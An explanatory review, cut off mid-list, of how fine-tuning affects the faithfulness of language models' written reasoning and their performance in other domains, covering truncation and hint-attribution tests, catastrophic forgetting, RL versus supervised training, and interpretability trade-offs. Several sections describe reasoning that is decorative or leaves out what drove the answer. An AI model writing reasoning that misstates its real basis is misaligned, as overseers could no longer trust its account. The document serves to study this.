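# Faithfulness and task performance when language models are fine-tuned across domains

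## What is being traded: two kinds of faithfulness, and task performance

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually to make it better at one kind of work. Companies and researchers fine-tune general models for medicine, law or programming, and they judge the result mainly by task performance, the share of test questions the model answers correctly. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Readers tend to take it as an account of how the model reached its answer. That account may be wrong, and fine-tuning can make it more or less accurate while also raising or lowering task performance.

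In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the United States medical licensing exams. The model then got about five percentage points more of the MedQA test questions right when it answered without reasoning, but its accuracy fell when it wrote out its reasoning first. To test faithfulness, the researchers also cut the model's reasoning short. After fine-tuning, the shortened reasoning generally led to the same answer as the full reasoning more often than before, so the later steps mattered less. Fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed little change in faithfulness on the same tests.

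*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) later found something similar with the reasoning left in place. Training Qwen2.5-7B on worked medical examples raised its accuracy, but the average contribution of each reasoning step towards the correct answer fell from 0.39 to 0.22 on the paper's scale.

### Reasoning faithfulness and source faithfulness

Reasoning faithfulness is how far a model's stated reasoning or explanation reflects what determined its answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) quotes the usual definition, from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), that faithful reasoning "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Researchers can't read that process directly from the model's weights, so they test for its consequences, most often by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Lobo and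 colleagues define faithfulness in line with this test, as the degree to which the reasoning steps influence the final answer.

That is a narrower idea than Jacovi and Goldberg's. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) call reasoning "decorative" when it does not drive the answer, and reserve "unfaithful" for reasoning that also misdescribes what did drive it. For example, a model might multiply the numbers from 1 to 5 internally, settle on 120 before it writes anything, and then write out the same multiplication. That text would be decorative but accurate. Lanham and colleagues also grant that reasoning produced after the fact need not be unfaithful, though they add that it has more ways of being so.

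Source faithfulness is how far an output reports or relies on the text the model was given rather than on what the model learned in training. It matters for summaries, for answers drawn from retrieved documents, and for questions that differ in some detail from a familiar version. Xu and colleagues took a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness and changed "acute" to "chronic". Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and again answered acetazolamide. Across the open-weight models they audited, 72.9% of edits to a patient's age or sex, a negation, or the severity of a condition led to neither a mention of the new detail in the reasoning nor a new answer.

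The mountain-sickness response may well have been faithful in the other sense. If the model did answer the familiar question about the acute form, its reasoning was an accurate record of a misreading. The opposite combination is also possible. A model that habitually chooses the first option could quote a passage about a drug trial accurately, pick the first option, and present the quotation as its reason. Such habits exist. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the answer options, GPT-4o-mini's result fell by 38.8 percentage points.

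Both kinds of faithfulness are distinct from correctness. A summary that repeats a false statement from its source is still faithful to the source. If a model miscalculates in its reasoning and reports the resulting figure, the reasoning still accurately shows how it reached its answer. Acetazolamide may be a good answer to the altered question, since two clinicians who reviewed 197 of Xu and colleagues' edits found the original answer still defensible, or at worst ambiguous, in 98.5% of them.

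One response that Lobo and colleagues print fails on both counts. The question is about a man with a painful eye and refers to a photograph. Before Lobo and colleagues fine-tuned it, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which reads only text, wrote that the photograph showed a characteristic ulcer, concluded in its reasoning that the man had herpes simplex keratitis, and then gave herpes zoster keratitis as its final answer. After training on CosmosQA, a set of common-sense reading questions, it wrote ten steps that mostly repeated that the patient's eye hurt and needed attention, and it again answered herpes zoster. Fine-tuning changes the faithfulness of models that were already only partly faithful.

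### Training methods, and what counts as another domain

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example outputs by adjusting its weights to make each next word of those outputs more probable. The school-mathematics dataset GSM8K includes worked steps in its examples, while MedQA provides only questions and answers. Training on answers alone does not directly teach the model how to reason, so any change in its reasoning is a side effect.

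Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on a wide collection of instructions paired with good responses. It turns a model that only continues text into one that does what a user asks. Most of the models discussed here were instruction-tuned before they were fine-tuned for a subject, so the starting model in a before-and-after comparison has often already been instruction-tuned.

Preference training uses pairs of outputs to the same prompt, labeled with which one a person or another model prefers but not with individual scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. It measures both against the model's starting probabilities to keep the model from drifting too far.

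In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs, a reward function scores each one, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For a multiple-choice medical question, the reward may be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. This rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, but it doesn't directly reward accurate reasoning unless the designers add a term for it. The reward can also come from a model of human preferences, as it did for the 175-billion-parameter assistant that Lanham and colleagues tested.

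LoRA (low-rank adaptation) determines which numbers in the model change, so it can be used with supervised fine-tuning, preference training or RL. It leaves an original weight matrix *W* fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to *W*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA at rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers, under 1% of the roughly 16.8 million that full training adjusts. Lobo and colleagues used QLoRA, a variant that also stores the frozen weights at 4-bit precision to save memory. Developers can try to preserve a model's earlier abilities with replay, which mixes old training examples into the new data. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) mixed 10,000 of a model's earlier instruction examples into 50,000 new ones.

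Cross-domain fine-tuning means training on one domain and measuring the effects on another, where "domain" can refer to at least the subject, the type of task, and the format of the answer. Lobo and colleagues sort their datasets by category, so for a model trained on MedQA, a second set of medical exam questions counts as the same domain and GSM8K counts as a different one. But GSM8K differs from MedQA in all three respects. Its subject is mathematics, its problems require calculation more than recall, and its answers are numbers rather than a choice among several options. The Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K fell sharply after MedQA training, but that result alone doesn't show whether the model got worse at arithmetic or began answering in the wrong format. Format can also vary while the subject stays the same. For example, Doi and colleagues trained models to name the word behind a judgement,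 then tested whether they could rewrite the sentence to reverse that judgement.

Subjects also differ in how much they depend on knowledge and on reasoning. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* separately measured how many reasoning steps were factually correct and how much each step helped. On four of five medical benchmarks, accuracy was more closely related to factual correctness than to how much the steps helped. Training that damages reasoning might therefore reduce accuracy only slightly on a medical exam but a lot in mathematics.

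### How the tests work

Lanham and colleagues illustrate their four tests with one problem, calculating 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. The full reasoning expands 5! to 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, multiplies to get 120, and then states the answer.

The early-answering test cuts the reasoning after some step and asks the model for its answer at once. If the model already gives 120 after the first line, it did not need the remaining lines; otherwise it did. Repeating the test over many questions and cutting points gives a curve that plots how often the early answer matches the one reached with the full reasoning against the share of the reasoning provided. The summary score is the area over this curve, and a larger area means that the answers depended more on the reasoning. When every answer is fixed before the reasoning starts, the curve is flat at 100% and the area is zero. If half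 of the answers match with no reasoning, three quarters at the midpoint and all of them at the end, the area is 0.25.

Lanham and colleagues measured an area of 0.44 on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and 0.02 on an easy set of school science questions. The area did not track how much reasoning improved accuracy, so reasoning can influence an answer without improving it. LogiQA, a logic test, had the second-highest area, 0.26, although reasoning raised accuracy on it by only about one point. On HellaSwag, a text-completion task, the area was 0.12 even though reasoning lowered accuracy by nearly five points.

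Lobo and colleagues adapt the test to single questions. If a four-step chain first yields its final answer after step three, they count three quarters of it as faithful. They also report the share of answers that stay the same after they cut the chain, where a higher share is worse.

Inserting mistakes works on the same principle. The experimenter changes the second line of the sum to "= 100", lets the model continue, and checks whether its final answer is 100 or 120. An answer of 100 is wrong, but it is evidence that the model used its reasoning.

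A filler test replaces the reasoning with a row of dots to check whether the extra text helps only by giving the model more computation before it answers. Lanham and colleagues found that dots gave no gain in accuracy over no reasoning at all, which is evidence against that explanation for the model they tested. Lobo and colleagues instead replace only the later steps with filler, and if the answer stays the same, they conclude that those steps did not matter.

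The paraphrase test rewords the reasoning, for example by changing "1x2x3x4x5" to "1 times 2 times 3 times 4 times 5". If rewording changed the answer, the answer would seem to depend on some feature of the phrasing that a human reader cannot see. A higher "same answer" score therefore counts in favour of faithfulness in this test, but against it in the truncation test.

Hint attribution tests whether a model's reasoning leaves out influences on its answer. Suppose each of 100 multiple-choice questions is given an added remark that a professor favours option C. If 40 answers switch to C, and the model's reasoning attributes the switch to the remark in 10 of those cases, hint attribution is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The calculation excludes the other 60 answers because the hint did not change them.

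Some explanations can be checked by editing the input as they suggest. Doi and colleagues use the sentence "I hate waking up early", which a model labels negative. The model may name the decisive word ("hate"), blank it out, or rewrite the sentence so that the label should flip ("I love waking up early"). The edited sentence then goes back to the model in a fresh session, and the explanation passes if the label changes. These scores need to be compared with the highest score possible, which can be well below 100% because in many sentences blanking out any single word doesn't change the label. On one sentiment dataset, the most influential word, found by blanking out each word in turn, passed 34% of the time, while the words that a 7-billion-parameter model named passed about 12% of the time.

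Simulatability measures how well a reader of the model's reasoning can predict its answer to a changed question. For example, a model might recommend acetazolamide to a climber because she will ascend 2,000 metres in a day. A reader, human or machine, predicts what the model would recommend if she took a week, and the experimenter then asks the model that question. The score is the share of correct predictions, and it is best compared with the score of a reader who never saw the reasoning.

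*Knowledge or Reasoning?* uses a different kind of measure, information gain. A separate, untrained model reads the reasoning step by step, and after each step the researchers record its perplexity on the correct answer, which is high when the model assigns that answer a low probability. The score is the average fall in perplexity per step. Because the intermediate values cancel, this equals the total fall divided by the number of steps, so a drop from 5 to 1 scores 1.0 over four steps but 0.5 over eight. Padding may therefore explain much of the decline from 0.39 to 0.22, which the paper itself attributes to redundant steps. The score also measures how much the text helps another model predict the answer, and is only indirect evidence of what the fine-tuned model relied on. The validity of the other tests is also disputed.

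### Three separate questions

"Does faithfulness trade off against performance?" can mean three things, and each needs its own experiment.

- Does training for accuracy lower faithfulness? Researchers train a model on correct answers, or reward it for them, and test its reasoning before and after.
- Does training for faithfulness lower accuracy? The examples or the reward now have to favour faithful explanations, and the task score is what might suffer.
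- Does training on one domain lower either of them on another? This calls for tests in a domain that the training data left out.

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. Training on bare answers might make reasoning less faithful merely because nothing in the training preserves faithfulness, and adding a faithfulness term could then restore it without reducing accuracy. Lobo and colleagues' experiment gives evidence on how accuracy training affects faithfulness and how medical training affects mathematics, but not on whether training for faithfulness reduces accuracy, because they did not try such training.

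Comparisons between finished models are weaker evidence on all three. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models gave less faithful reasoning on most of their tasks. Xu and colleagues found that Med42-8B, a medical model, scored about ten points above general models of similar size, but was no better at distinguishing meaningful edits from harmless ones in its answers. Models like these differ in size, data and much else besides fine-tuning, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect.

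## Theory: why training on one domain is expected to lower performance on others

Lobo and colleagues trained their Llama model only on medical questions, and its accuracy on school mathematics fell. Losing an earlier ability through later training on something else is called catastrophic forgetting, and researchers have studied it since at least 1989. A model uses the same weights for every subject, so changing them to improve its medical answers also changes how it computes mathematical ones. Whether this harms the mathematical answers depends on the direction of the weight change.

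### One training step, two domains

Training lowers a loss, a number that is small when the model gives high probability to the desired outputs. Let L_A be the loss on domain A, say medicine, and L_B the loss on domain B, say mathematics. The gradient g_A has one entry for each weight in the model, and that entry is the rate at which L_A rises as the weight increases. A training step on A subtracts η g_A from the weights, where η is the learning rate. Over a short distance a loss changes almost linearly, so its change is the dot product of its gradient with the movement:

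change in L_A ≈ g_A · (−η g_A) = −η (g_A · g_A)

change in L_B ≈ g_B · (−η g_A) = −η (g_A · g_B)

The loss on A cannot rise, because the dot product of a vector with itself is never negative. The loss on B rises whenever the gradients g_A and g_B point more than 90 degrees apart, because their dot product is then negative.

Suppose the model has only two weights, with g_A = (3, 1), g_B = (−1, 2) and η = 0.1. The step on A moves the weights by (−0.3, −0.1). A's loss falls by 0.1 × (9 + 1) = 1.0. The dot product of the two gradients is −3 + 2 = −1, so B's loss rises by 0.1. The conflict lies entirely in the first weight, which training on A lowers although raising it would reduce B's loss. Lowering the second weight reduces both losses.

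If replay adds examples from B, the step follows the sum of the two gradients, (2, 3). A's loss then falls by 0.1 × (6 + 3) = 0.9 and B's by 0.1 × (−2 + 6) = 0.4. Compared with training on A alone, A's loss falls by a tenth less, and B's loss falls instead of rising.

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, derive the same result and test it on five small Qwen and Llama models. They had each model answer a benchmark's questions, trained it on those it got wrong, and counted how many it forgot, meaning that it had answered them correctly before training but not after. Among the questions whose gradients opposed the training gradient, they compared the most strongly opposed third with the most weakly opposed third. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects, Qwen2.5-1.5B forgot 48.9% of the strongly opposed questions and 1.4% of the weakly opposed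 ones. The difference was much smaller for Llama-3.2-3B on MedQA, where it forgot 12.6% and 11.1%. All the questions in each comparison came from one benchmark, so the experiment shows interference between questions more directly than between domains.

The same researchers then froze every weight on which the two gradients had opposite signs. In the two-weight example, that leaves only the second weight to train, so A's loss falls by 0.1 instead of 1.0. Their real models, however, learned just as much with those weights frozen. Qwen2.5-1.5B learned 168 new MMLU questions either way, and freezing the weights reduced the number of old questions it forgot from 188 to 0. But the method needs the old questions to calculate their gradients.

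The formula holds for one small step. A model that has trained well on B is near a minimum of B's loss, where g_B is close to zero and the first-order term almost vanishes. The damage then depends on curvature, or how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from the minimum. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, find that reducing the learning rate during pretraining, a common practice, leaves the model in a sharper minimum and makes later forgetting worse. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives an upper bound on the forgetting in each step. The bound grows with the learning rate times the square root of the current training loss. Text to which the model assigns low probability has a high loss, so the bound is higher for unfamiliar text than for text the model might have written.

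### Spare capacity and replay

It is not obvious why two domains should conflict, because among billions of weights, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and a step along one gradient has no first-order effect on the loss of a task whose gradient is perpendicular to it. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) inserts a task into ordinary training text and compares the gradients of the two on the neurons that matter most for the task. It measures their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.10 in a model with 20 million parameters and almost exactly zero in one with a billion.

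Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, attribute the conflict between domains to limited capacity. A transformer can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter, and once it is full, it can learn new material only by overwriting old. They pretrained small models on a mixture of English and Spanish and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model pretrained on 20 tokens (word pieces) per parameter could improve its Spanish and keep its English, but a model pretrained on 17,000 per parameter had to trade one for the other. Some developers now train small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run, and on this account such models should be the hardest to fine-tune without forgetting.

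When a model has room for all the tasks, replay removes most of the forgetting. Marek and colleagues taught a tiny model addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn, and it lost each earlier task completely. It kept them all when, before each new task, they generated examples with a frozen copy of the model and mixed them into the training data. Self-generated text also helps when the original training data are secret. Given only the marker that opens a document, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct writes text that resembles its pretraining data. Researchers trained it to write Verilog, a hardware description language, while penalising any change in its predictions on that text. Its average score on three science and general-knowledge tests barely fell. Such a penalty has no effect at the start, when the model still matches its original, and grows as its predictions drift.

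The choice of replay data can strongly affect how much a model forgets. When Marek and colleagues instead trained the model in the ordinary way on another developer's pretraining data, it forgot more than with no replay, perhaps because the substitute text was also a new domain. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a safer mixture for a large model that combines the starting model's published training data with the unmodified model's responses.

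### What the model loses

Gradients can be used to predict when a loss will rise, but they don't show what has gone wrong inside the model. Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed that fine-tuning distorts pretrained features, the internal representations that earlier layers produce and later layers use. Training adapts these features to the new examples, and the later layers then work less well with the features of inputs from other domains. If so, models whose features change more should forget more.

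In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) collected data relevant to this prediction. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model without instruction tuning, only on mathematics. For supervised fine-tuning, they generated worked solutions with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, with its extended reasoning on or off, and kept those with correct answers. For reinforcement learning, they rewarded correct answers to the same problems. They then measured how far the average features had moved, and tested the models on mathematics and on four tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation.

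| Model | Mathematics, average score | Non-reasoning tasks, average score | Feature shift on non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 45.7 | – |
| Supervised, extended reasoning | 49.8 | 21.1 | 38.2 |
| Supervised, no extended reasoning | 32.3 | 29.0 | 113.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 53.2 | 36.9 |

Huan and colleagues interpret the small shift under RL as support for the feature account, but the other models' results fit it badly. Supervised training with extended reasoning moved the features only slightly more than RL did, yet that model scored 32 points lower on the non-reasoning tasks. It also scored lower than the model whose features had moved three times as far. Supervised training did not harm everything outside mathematics, either. With extended reasoning, the average over four other reasoning tests rose from 30.2 to 45.3, although the coding score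 among them fell from 29.7 to 21.9.

Some of the losses look more like a problem of answer format than lost knowledge. HaluEval, one of the four non-reasoning tests, asks for a yes-or-no judgement on whether a text contains invented content. A model that had only lost knowledge would still score about 50% by guessing, but the two supervised models scored 2.3% and 3.3%, so most of their answers were probably in a form that the grader could not read. The base model's score of 35.7% suggests that it had the same problem to a lesser degree, and part of RL's gain on these tasks may come from learning to give a readable answer.

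*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows that, in a simple linear classifier, training on correct demonstrations still causes forgetting if the model also fits their style, because fitting the style can move the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. The proof covers only single-token outputs. If format explains forgetting, losses should occur mainly on tasks that need a different kind of answer. Results in *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) suggest that format is not the whole explanation. After supervised training on LIMO, a small set of worked mathematics problems, Llama3-8B-Instruct's results on MMLU-Pro fell by 11.97% in engineering, 3.72% in law and 0.12% in business. MMLU-Pro uses multiple-choice questions in every subject, so format alone would not produce such different losses. Engineering also fell the most of the three, although it is close to mathematics.

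Another possibility is that the model keeps an ability but ordinary prompts no longer bring it out. If so, performance should fall less on tests that only require the model to score given options than on tests that require it to write. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found this pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the decline was in code, mathematics, instruction following and responses to unsafe requests, which all required written answers, while four tests with fixed options stayed comparatively stable. But the two groups of tests also measure different abilities, and writing a program may be easier to disrupt than recognising a fact. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same ability in both forms to determine whether the model has lost the knowledge or ordinary prompts no longer bring it out.

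### Reinforcement learning and distance from the original model

Forgetting might also depend simply on how far the model's behaviour has moved, whatever the inner cause. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions p and q over the same outputs,

KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)],

with the sum running over every output y. It is zero when the distributions agree, and it grows as q gives little probability to outputs that p makes likely. Swapping p and q generally changes the value.

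Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that this distance explains why RL forgets less than supervised fine-tuning. Part of their evidence comes from a toy task in which a small network sees a handwritten digit and any answer of the same parity is correct. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the original network answers "2" with probability 0.6, "8" with probability 0.2, and some odd digit with probability 0.2. RL samples the network's own answers and rewards the even ones. If it removes the odd answers and keeps the ratio between the even ones, "2" ends at 0.75 and "8" at 0.25, and KL(new || original) is log 1.25, or about 0.22. Supervised fine-tuning on labels that are always "8" moves all the probability to "8", and the divergence is log 5, or about 1.61. Both networks now always answer correctly, but the supervised one's divergence from the original is about seven times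 as large.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained the network both ways and measured how much it forgot of an earlier task, recognising items of clothing. A curve fitted to KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Measures of change in the weights predicted forgetting less well (R² between 0.34 and 0.58), as did changes in internal activations (0.52 and 0.55), which is further evidence against the simplest form of the feature account. In language models, the fit with KL divergence was looser (R² = 0.71). The best predictor was KL(original || new), whereas the theorem that RL finds the nearest solution concerns KL(new || original). The direction made little difference in the toy task, where KL(new || original) also reached an R² of 0.93.

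Two further experiments support distance as the explanation, rather than a special property of RL. In the first, the researchers calculated the supervised labels that would reach perfect accuracy with the least divergence, and a network trained on them forgot less than the RL network did. In the second, they compared four methods of training a language model on chemistry questions. One method trained only on the model's own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, and behaved like RL. Another learned from both right and wrong answers, all taken from outside the model, and behaved like supervised fine-tuning. These results suggest that forgetting depends on whether the training outputs come from the model itself.

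They tested the practical consequence by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with dozens of settings each for RL and supervised fine-tuning. As RL improved accuracy on the new task, the average score on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task only when that average fell substantially, and it fell most after training on mathematics.

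Other papers have found the same difference between the methods but a weaker link to KL divergence. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, and in some cases a larger divergence did not bring more forgetting. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a family of DeepSeek reasoning models kept almost all of their ability to follow instructions after further RL. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as it learns to answer science questions. Supervised fine-tuning disrupted more of the model's existing circuits of attention heads than RL did, but the model learned the task more slowly with RL. Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot explain why a larger divergence on the new task should damage old abilities.

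### How much depends on the settings

Joshi and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to cause so much forgetting. Researchers normally choose the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per update) that give the best score on the new task. When Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to call software tools, lowering both settings reduced the score on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points more on a set of earlier abilities. On chemistry questions, a setting chosen both to learn the task and to limit forgetting raised the chemistry score by 34.6 points and lowered other scores by 1.4. Choosing by the chemistry score alone would have raised it by another 2.2 points and lowered the other scores by another 7.1.

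The researchers mainly compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, in which the model writes its own answer and a copy of it that has seen the example answer supplies the corrections. The two methods performed about equally on chemistry and tool use once both were tuned for retention. But on questions from the American bar exam, self-distillation gained 18.5 points and supervised fine-tuning gained 7.3 when performance elsewhere was allowed to fall by at most three points. So the source of the training outputs can still matter even with careful settings.

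The evidence against RL's advantage is more limited. Joshi and colleagues reran one comparison from *Retaining by Doing*, with Llama-3.1-8B trained on MMLU, and found that a gentler supervised run matched RL's gain with essentially no forgetting. This single counterexample does not overturn the result of Shenfeld and colleagues, who had already compared the methods across many settings, but it does make any comparison that tries only one supervised setting hard to interpret. Marek and colleagues found that lower learning rates need many more training steps to reach the same result, and that replay allows fast training at a high rate without the usual forgetting.

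LoRA also appears to limit forgetting, since it trains so few parameters. Biderman and colleagues reported this in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). But the gradient argument doesn't guarantee it, because a low-rank update can still point against the gradient of another domain, and a small change to the weights can change the outputs a great deal. Yang and colleagues also saw forgetting under LoRA. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more, which shows that learning less doesn't always mean forgetting less. However, they used the same low learning rate for both methods, and LoRA usually needs a higher one, so their result is weak evidence about how a well-tuned LoRA run compares.

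### A case in which general ability survived

*LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) describes narrow training that left general ability largely intact. Jev is a proprietary decision model that returns a probability for each option on a list, such as the departments that could handle a customer's message, without writing any text. Li and Wagle turned two ordinary language models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, into models of this kind. They trained each on several mixtures of examples. Some mixtures consisted mainly of messages to sort by intent, while others added reasoning questions and long documents.

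The models improved mainly on tasks similar to their training data. On Banking77, which asks a model to sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories, the 4B model rose from 69.0% to between 74.0% and 76.7%, and the 0.6B model from 22.2% to about 60%. Neither model gained much general knowledge, but across six training runs, the 4B model's average on four tests of mathematics, instruction following, trivia and word prediction never fell below its original 67.3% and reached 69.0%. Its score on questions about images also rose slightly, although the training did not include any.

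Li and Wagle took precautions that are not part of ordinary fine-tuning. Their loss compares only the listed options with one another. They also added penalties, which they call anchors, on KL divergence from the original model at and around the answer. They used a low learning rate for full training, and each run made at most one pass through its data.

Even so, training the 4B model on the intent mixture alone, for a full pass, lowered its score from 77.1% to 73.1% on MMLU and from 81.4% to 74.9% on JevBench, a varied set of 231 decision problems. Nearly all the yes-or-no questions it newly got wrong had "no" as the correct answer, and it gave less probability to options such as "none of these". The training data contained no yes-or-no questions, and "none of these" was correct in only 250 of 95,461 examples. With reasoning questions and long documents added, and far fewer examples in total,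 the model scored 77.3% on MMLU and 80.1% on JevBench. Training on a narrow set of answers had biased the model's responses, as the format account predicts, and more varied examples mostly prevented this bias.

Removing the anchors exposed a failure that did not show in the test scores. With the most varied mixture, accuracy stayed about the same, but the 4B model kept writing after it had given its answer on 69 of the 231 JevBench problems. The smaller model sometimes produced chat replies that did not end. LoRA did not prevent these faults. With anchors, it gave the 4B model its best JevBench score without extended reasoning, 84.0%, compared with 80.1% for full training. An evaluation that only scores options can therefore show no loss of general ability even when the model's ordinary writing has broken down.

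### When to expect a decline

There is most reason to expect a loss when a small, heavily pretrained model is trained on text unlike its pretraining data, at a high learning rate and with nothing to preserve its earlier behaviour. Examples that all share one answer format add to the risk, especially for tasks that require a different format or longer writing. Lobo and colleagues' medical training examples shared one format, so the fall in mathematics performance is unsurprising. A difference in subject is not enough to predict a loss, since results in engineering, law and business were uneven.

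Developers have less reason to expect a decline when the model has spare capacity and they use replay or a KL penalty, or when they train on the model's own outputs, as RL does. A low learning rate alone may be enough if they choose it by testing old abilities as well as the new one. It was not enough for the bar exam, where Joshi and colleagues' best trade-off from supervised training gained 23.3 points on the exam but lost 9.9 elsewhere.

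## Theory: must faithful reasoning cost accuracy?

Forgetting lowers accuracy on subjects that the new training leaves out. Some researchers expect faithful reasoning to also lower accuracy on the task the model is learning. This idea comes from an older dispute over interpretable models, whose workings a person can follow directly.

### The older dispute over interpretability

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argue that a complex model performs better than a simple one when the pattern in the data is complex, the examples cover a wide range of cases, and there are enough of them to fit the model. Choosing a simple model for its readability then reduces performance. They accept that a complex model need not do better when the data are well structured and the variables informative.

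Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that the trade-off is necessary. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors, but three rules based on age, sex and prior offences had similar error rates on data from one Florida county. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. She gained more by interpreting the results and then correcting the data. She also criticises a chart from the American defence research agency DARPA that shows accuracy falling as explainability rises, because it is not based on data and its axes have no units.

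Rudin's theoretical argument is about what she calls the Rashomon set, all the models whose accuracy is close to the best. When data are limited, there are often many such models, and they can differ greatly in form. A large and varied set probably includes an interpretable model, but this does not prove that one exists for a given task, and Rudin grants that it may be hard to find. A later survey, *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), restates both positions and adds that research on the trade-off needs standard measures of how good an explanation is.

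The dispute applies only partly to written reasoning. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites Barredo Arrieta's survey as part of its evidence that accuracy often comes at the expense of faithfulness or interpretability. But the survey's argument is about simple models versus complex ones, and a language model doesn't have to become simpler for its reasoning to be faithful. Rudin's strongest examples don't apply easily either, since they use tables of meaningful variables rather than text. Her Rashomon argument is more likely to apply, because two language models with the same score may reach their answers differently, and one may explain its process more faithfully.

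### The constrained-optimum argument

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, avoid having to define interpretability. They treat it as a restriction on which models a learning algorithm may choose. With faithfulness in its place, the argument is:

1. The faithful models are a subset of all the models that training could produce.
2. The best model in a subset cannot be more accurate than the best model in the whole set.
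3. Requiring faithfulness can therefore lower the best achievable accuracy or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it.

If H is the set of all models, H_F the faithful ones and R(h) the error rate of model h, then

min R(h) over H ≤ min R(h) over H_F.

The argument is valid, but it does not show that faithfulness must reduce accuracy. If one of the most accurate models is also faithful, then the best faithful model is as accurate as the best model overall.

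Dziugaite and colleagues sort models into just two groups, while faithfulness comes in degrees. The same reasoning still applies. For each level of faithfulness, one can ask how accurate a model at that level or above could be. A stricter level rules out more models, so the best accuracy falls or stays the same. These best values form a frontier, as in this invented example:

| Minimum faithfulness score | Best possible accuracy |
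|---|---|
| 40 | 90% |
| 60 | 86% |
| 80 | 75% |

A model with a faithfulness score of 40 and an accuracy of 70% lies inside this frontier, so better training could improve both, for example to 60 and 80%. A model with a score of 60 and an accuracy of 86% is on the frontier, and raising its faithfulness to 80 would lower its accuracy by at least 11 points.

Nobody knows where the real frontier lies, and trained models generally fall short of it. Dziugaite and colleagues split a trained model's error into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the permitted set, and estimation error is the extra error from ending up with a worse model because training data is limited. Suppose approximation error is 8% when all models are permitted and 10% when only faithful ones are. Suppose also that estimation error is 7% and 3% respectively, because a smaller set leaves less room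 for overfitting. The unrestricted model then has 15% error and the faithful one 13%, so the restriction has improved accuracy. With much more data, the estimation errors might shrink to 1% and 0.5%, and the unrestricted model would be more accurate, with 9% error against 10.5%.

A restriction can also reduce accuracy by more than the frontier suggests, because it can make a good model harder to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example from logic, where a learner must find a rule made of three groups of conditions joined by "or". Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can reliably learn a rule in that form, but an efficient algorithm can learn an equivalent formula that is much longer and less readable. The best possible accuracy is the same in both cases, but only an unrestricted learner can reach it in practice.

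### The shortcut argument

A more specific reason to expect a cost comes from how a model might reach its answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, distinguish two routes. Information can pass from the prompt P through the chain of thought C to the answer A, or it can go straight from P to A. They require three things of faithful reasoning:

- Sufficiency: the reasoning largely determines the answer, so the uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
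- Completeness: once the reasoning is known, the prompt provides almost no further information about the answer, so I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
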